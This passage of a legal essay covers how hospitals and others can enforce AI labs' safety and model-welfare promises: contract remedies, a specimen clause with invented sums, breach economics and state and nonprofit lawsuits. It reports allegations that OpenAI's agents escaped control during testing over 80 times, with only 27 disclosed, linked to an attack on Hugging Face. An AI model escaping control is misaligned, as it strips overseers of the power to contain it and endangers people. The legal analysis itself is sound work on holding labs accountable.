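The promise has to be specific enough for a court to supervise. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because judges might have had to rule repeatedly on whether it was running the shop properly. An order to "operate the model safely" would raise the same difficulty. Orders to stop offering the model for triage, publish an assessment by Friday or keep a copy of the weights would be much easier to supervise.

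Timing matters most for the weights, since no order can restore them after the lab has deleted every copy. The contract should require 60 days' notice before any deletion, so that the enforcer has time to ask for an order to stop it.

A customer can terminate without proving loss or getting a judge's approval first. If a hospital leaves with twelve months remaining and the contract cancels its minimum spend, the lab loses $3 million in revenue. Leaving protects the hospital's own patients, but patients elsewhere still depend on the same model. Leaving over a welfare breach also doesn't change how the lab treats the model, unless the lab wants the customer back.

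The following paragraphs would add these remedies to the specimen clause. The charity and the sums are invented.

1. The Foundation, a charity that both parties have chosen, may enforce the safety and welfare paragraphs in its own name. Nobody may remove or change this right without its written consent.
2. For each day that the Lab wrongly fails to suspend the Model for triage, it shall pay the Customer $15,000, up to a total of $3 million. The parties estimate that checking the Model's answers by hand would cost the Customer about this much.
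3. An emergency arbitrator may order the Lab to suspend the Model, publish an assessment or preserve the weights within five days of a request.
4. The losing side in a claim shall pay the winner's reasonable legal costs.

The Foundation might hesitate over the last paragraph, because it would owe the lab's costs if it lost. Making only the lab pay wouldn't solve this under California law, which generally lets whichever party wins recover its legal fees, even if the contract gives that right to only one side. The hospital could instead pay for insurance to cover the Foundation's costs.

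### Whether breaking the promise pays

Suppose that suspending a faulty model would cost a lab $20 million in lost sales. If the lab ignores the trigger, the hospital has a 30% chance of discovering the breach, bringing a claim and winning the full $3 million. Breaking the promise would then cost the lab $0.9 million on average (30% of $3 million), compared with $20 million for keeping it, so a lab that cared only about money would break it.

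The lab's expected cost rises with each additional customer that has the same clause. If *G* is the lab's gain, *p* is each customer's chance of success and *L* is the sum each can recover, the expected cost exceeds the gain when the number of customers is greater than *G* / (*p* × *L*). Here that is $20 million / $0.9 million, or about 22.2, so at least 23 customers must have the clause. Their claims would cost the lab $20.7 million on average.

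Small changes to the assumptions matter a lot. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Expected cost per contract | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900,000 | 23 |
| The chance of success is 80% | $2.4 million | 9 |
| Each customer can recover $6 million | $1.8 million | 12 |
| Only half the customers would ever bring a claim | $450,000 | 45 |
| Each customer can recover only $100,000 | $30,000 | 667 |

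In the last row, there is no fixed sum, and each customer has to prove its loss and can prove only $100,000. Under the invented daily payment, a customer reaches $3 million only after 200 days of breach. A lab that broke the promise for a month would owe each customer $450,000, though it would also gain less from the breach. Raising the chance that a claim succeeds helps more than doubling the payment does, so an objective test and a monthly report from the evaluator may help the hospital more than a higher cap.

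The calculation also assumes that the lab's gain doesn't grow with the number of customers who have the clause. It leaves out the lab's legal costs, harm to its reputation and the loss of customers, all of which would make a breach less attractive.

It also assumes that the claims aren't all won or lost together. The average cost is the same either way, but the risk differs greatly. If the 23 claims are independent, the lab has about a 56% chance of paying out more than it gained, and almost no chance of paying nothing. If one disputed question, such as whether the test was valid, decides them all, the lab has a 70% chance of paying nothing and a 30% chance of paying $69 million. A lab under pressure to show sales this year might take that gamble. Real claims over the same model and the same clause would probably be closer to the second case.

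A customer also has to think that suing is worthwhile. A hospital with a 30% chance of winning $3 million should expect to lose money by suing if it would have to spend $1 million on lawyers and couldn't recover its legal costs. Sharing the expense would help, but many standard terms prevent it. Newman and Sawicki found that 51% of the generative AI terms they studied require arbitration and 47% bar class actions, though both figures are lower than those an earlier study found in other industries. The hospitals should therefore reserve the right to bring their claims together and let the Foundation run the case for all of them.

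### Enforcement from outside the contract

The state can sue a lab without having signed a contract with it. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta used it to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while breaking its internal policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the community shares. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it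 has strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit matters for safety promises because the state doesn't have to rely on a contract term. Even if a merger clause keeps a lab's public assurances out of a hospital's contract, the attorney general can still argue that those assurances misled people.

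The state can also ask for more than a customer could. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants OpenAI to end the alleged practices under court order, return improperly obtained money, and surrender any profits from the violations. Surrendering the profits would remove the $20 million gain in the calculation above.

Bonta is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Eighty violations by each defendant would bring the total to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each misled user, and there were a million of them, the total would be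 $5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a broad count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with individual communications counted as violations.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state brings claims under its own trade-practices law, among others, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

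Private groups can use California's law too. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), and they aren't asking for damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, damages are a poor remedy for the worst cases because nobody could pay them.

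The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that a medical association could qualify by diverting staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits will presumably make a similar argument. They must then persuade a judge to halt the work of five companies, which is asking for far more than an order to correct misleading statements.

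Neither California case is a reliable way for a hospital to protect its patients. The attorney general can settle on terms that don't mention triage, and a ban on deploying new models could prevent a lab from supplying a corrected one. Both suits also concern danger to people. For AI welfare, consumer law might help if a lab sold subscriptions by promising to preserve its models and then deleted them. But if a lab never promised to prevent cruelty to its models, consumer law gives nobody a claim for it.
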